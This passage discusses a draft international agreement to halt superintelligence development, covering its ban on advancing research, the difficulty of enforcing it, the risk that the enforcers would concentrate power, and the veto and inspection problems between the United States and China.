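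Because algorithms keep improving, the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper. It would also let officials decide which ideas in computer science people may pursue. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but accept that the political will doesn't exist. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, likewise thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, though Trump and Xi might cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks.

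The most serious objection to a ban is that it could produce the concentration of power that many of its supporters fear. Whoever enforced it would know where the world's advanced chips were, have access to the data centres that held them, and decide who could use them. If the enforcers secretly trained a powerful model, they would have no lawful competitor. The ban would also increase the reward for any state that cheated successfully, because its rivals would have stopped.

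The draft's limits would also apply to its leading members. Inspectors from rival countries could watch each other, and several bodies could share control of the chip records so that none could act alone. These safeguards would make it harder for the enforcers to run a secret project. But if the United States and China could each veto action against themselves, the agreement would have little power over the two countries most able to break it. Without a veto, both would have to accept an authority that could shut down their data centres, and so far neither has agreed even to let the other inspect them.
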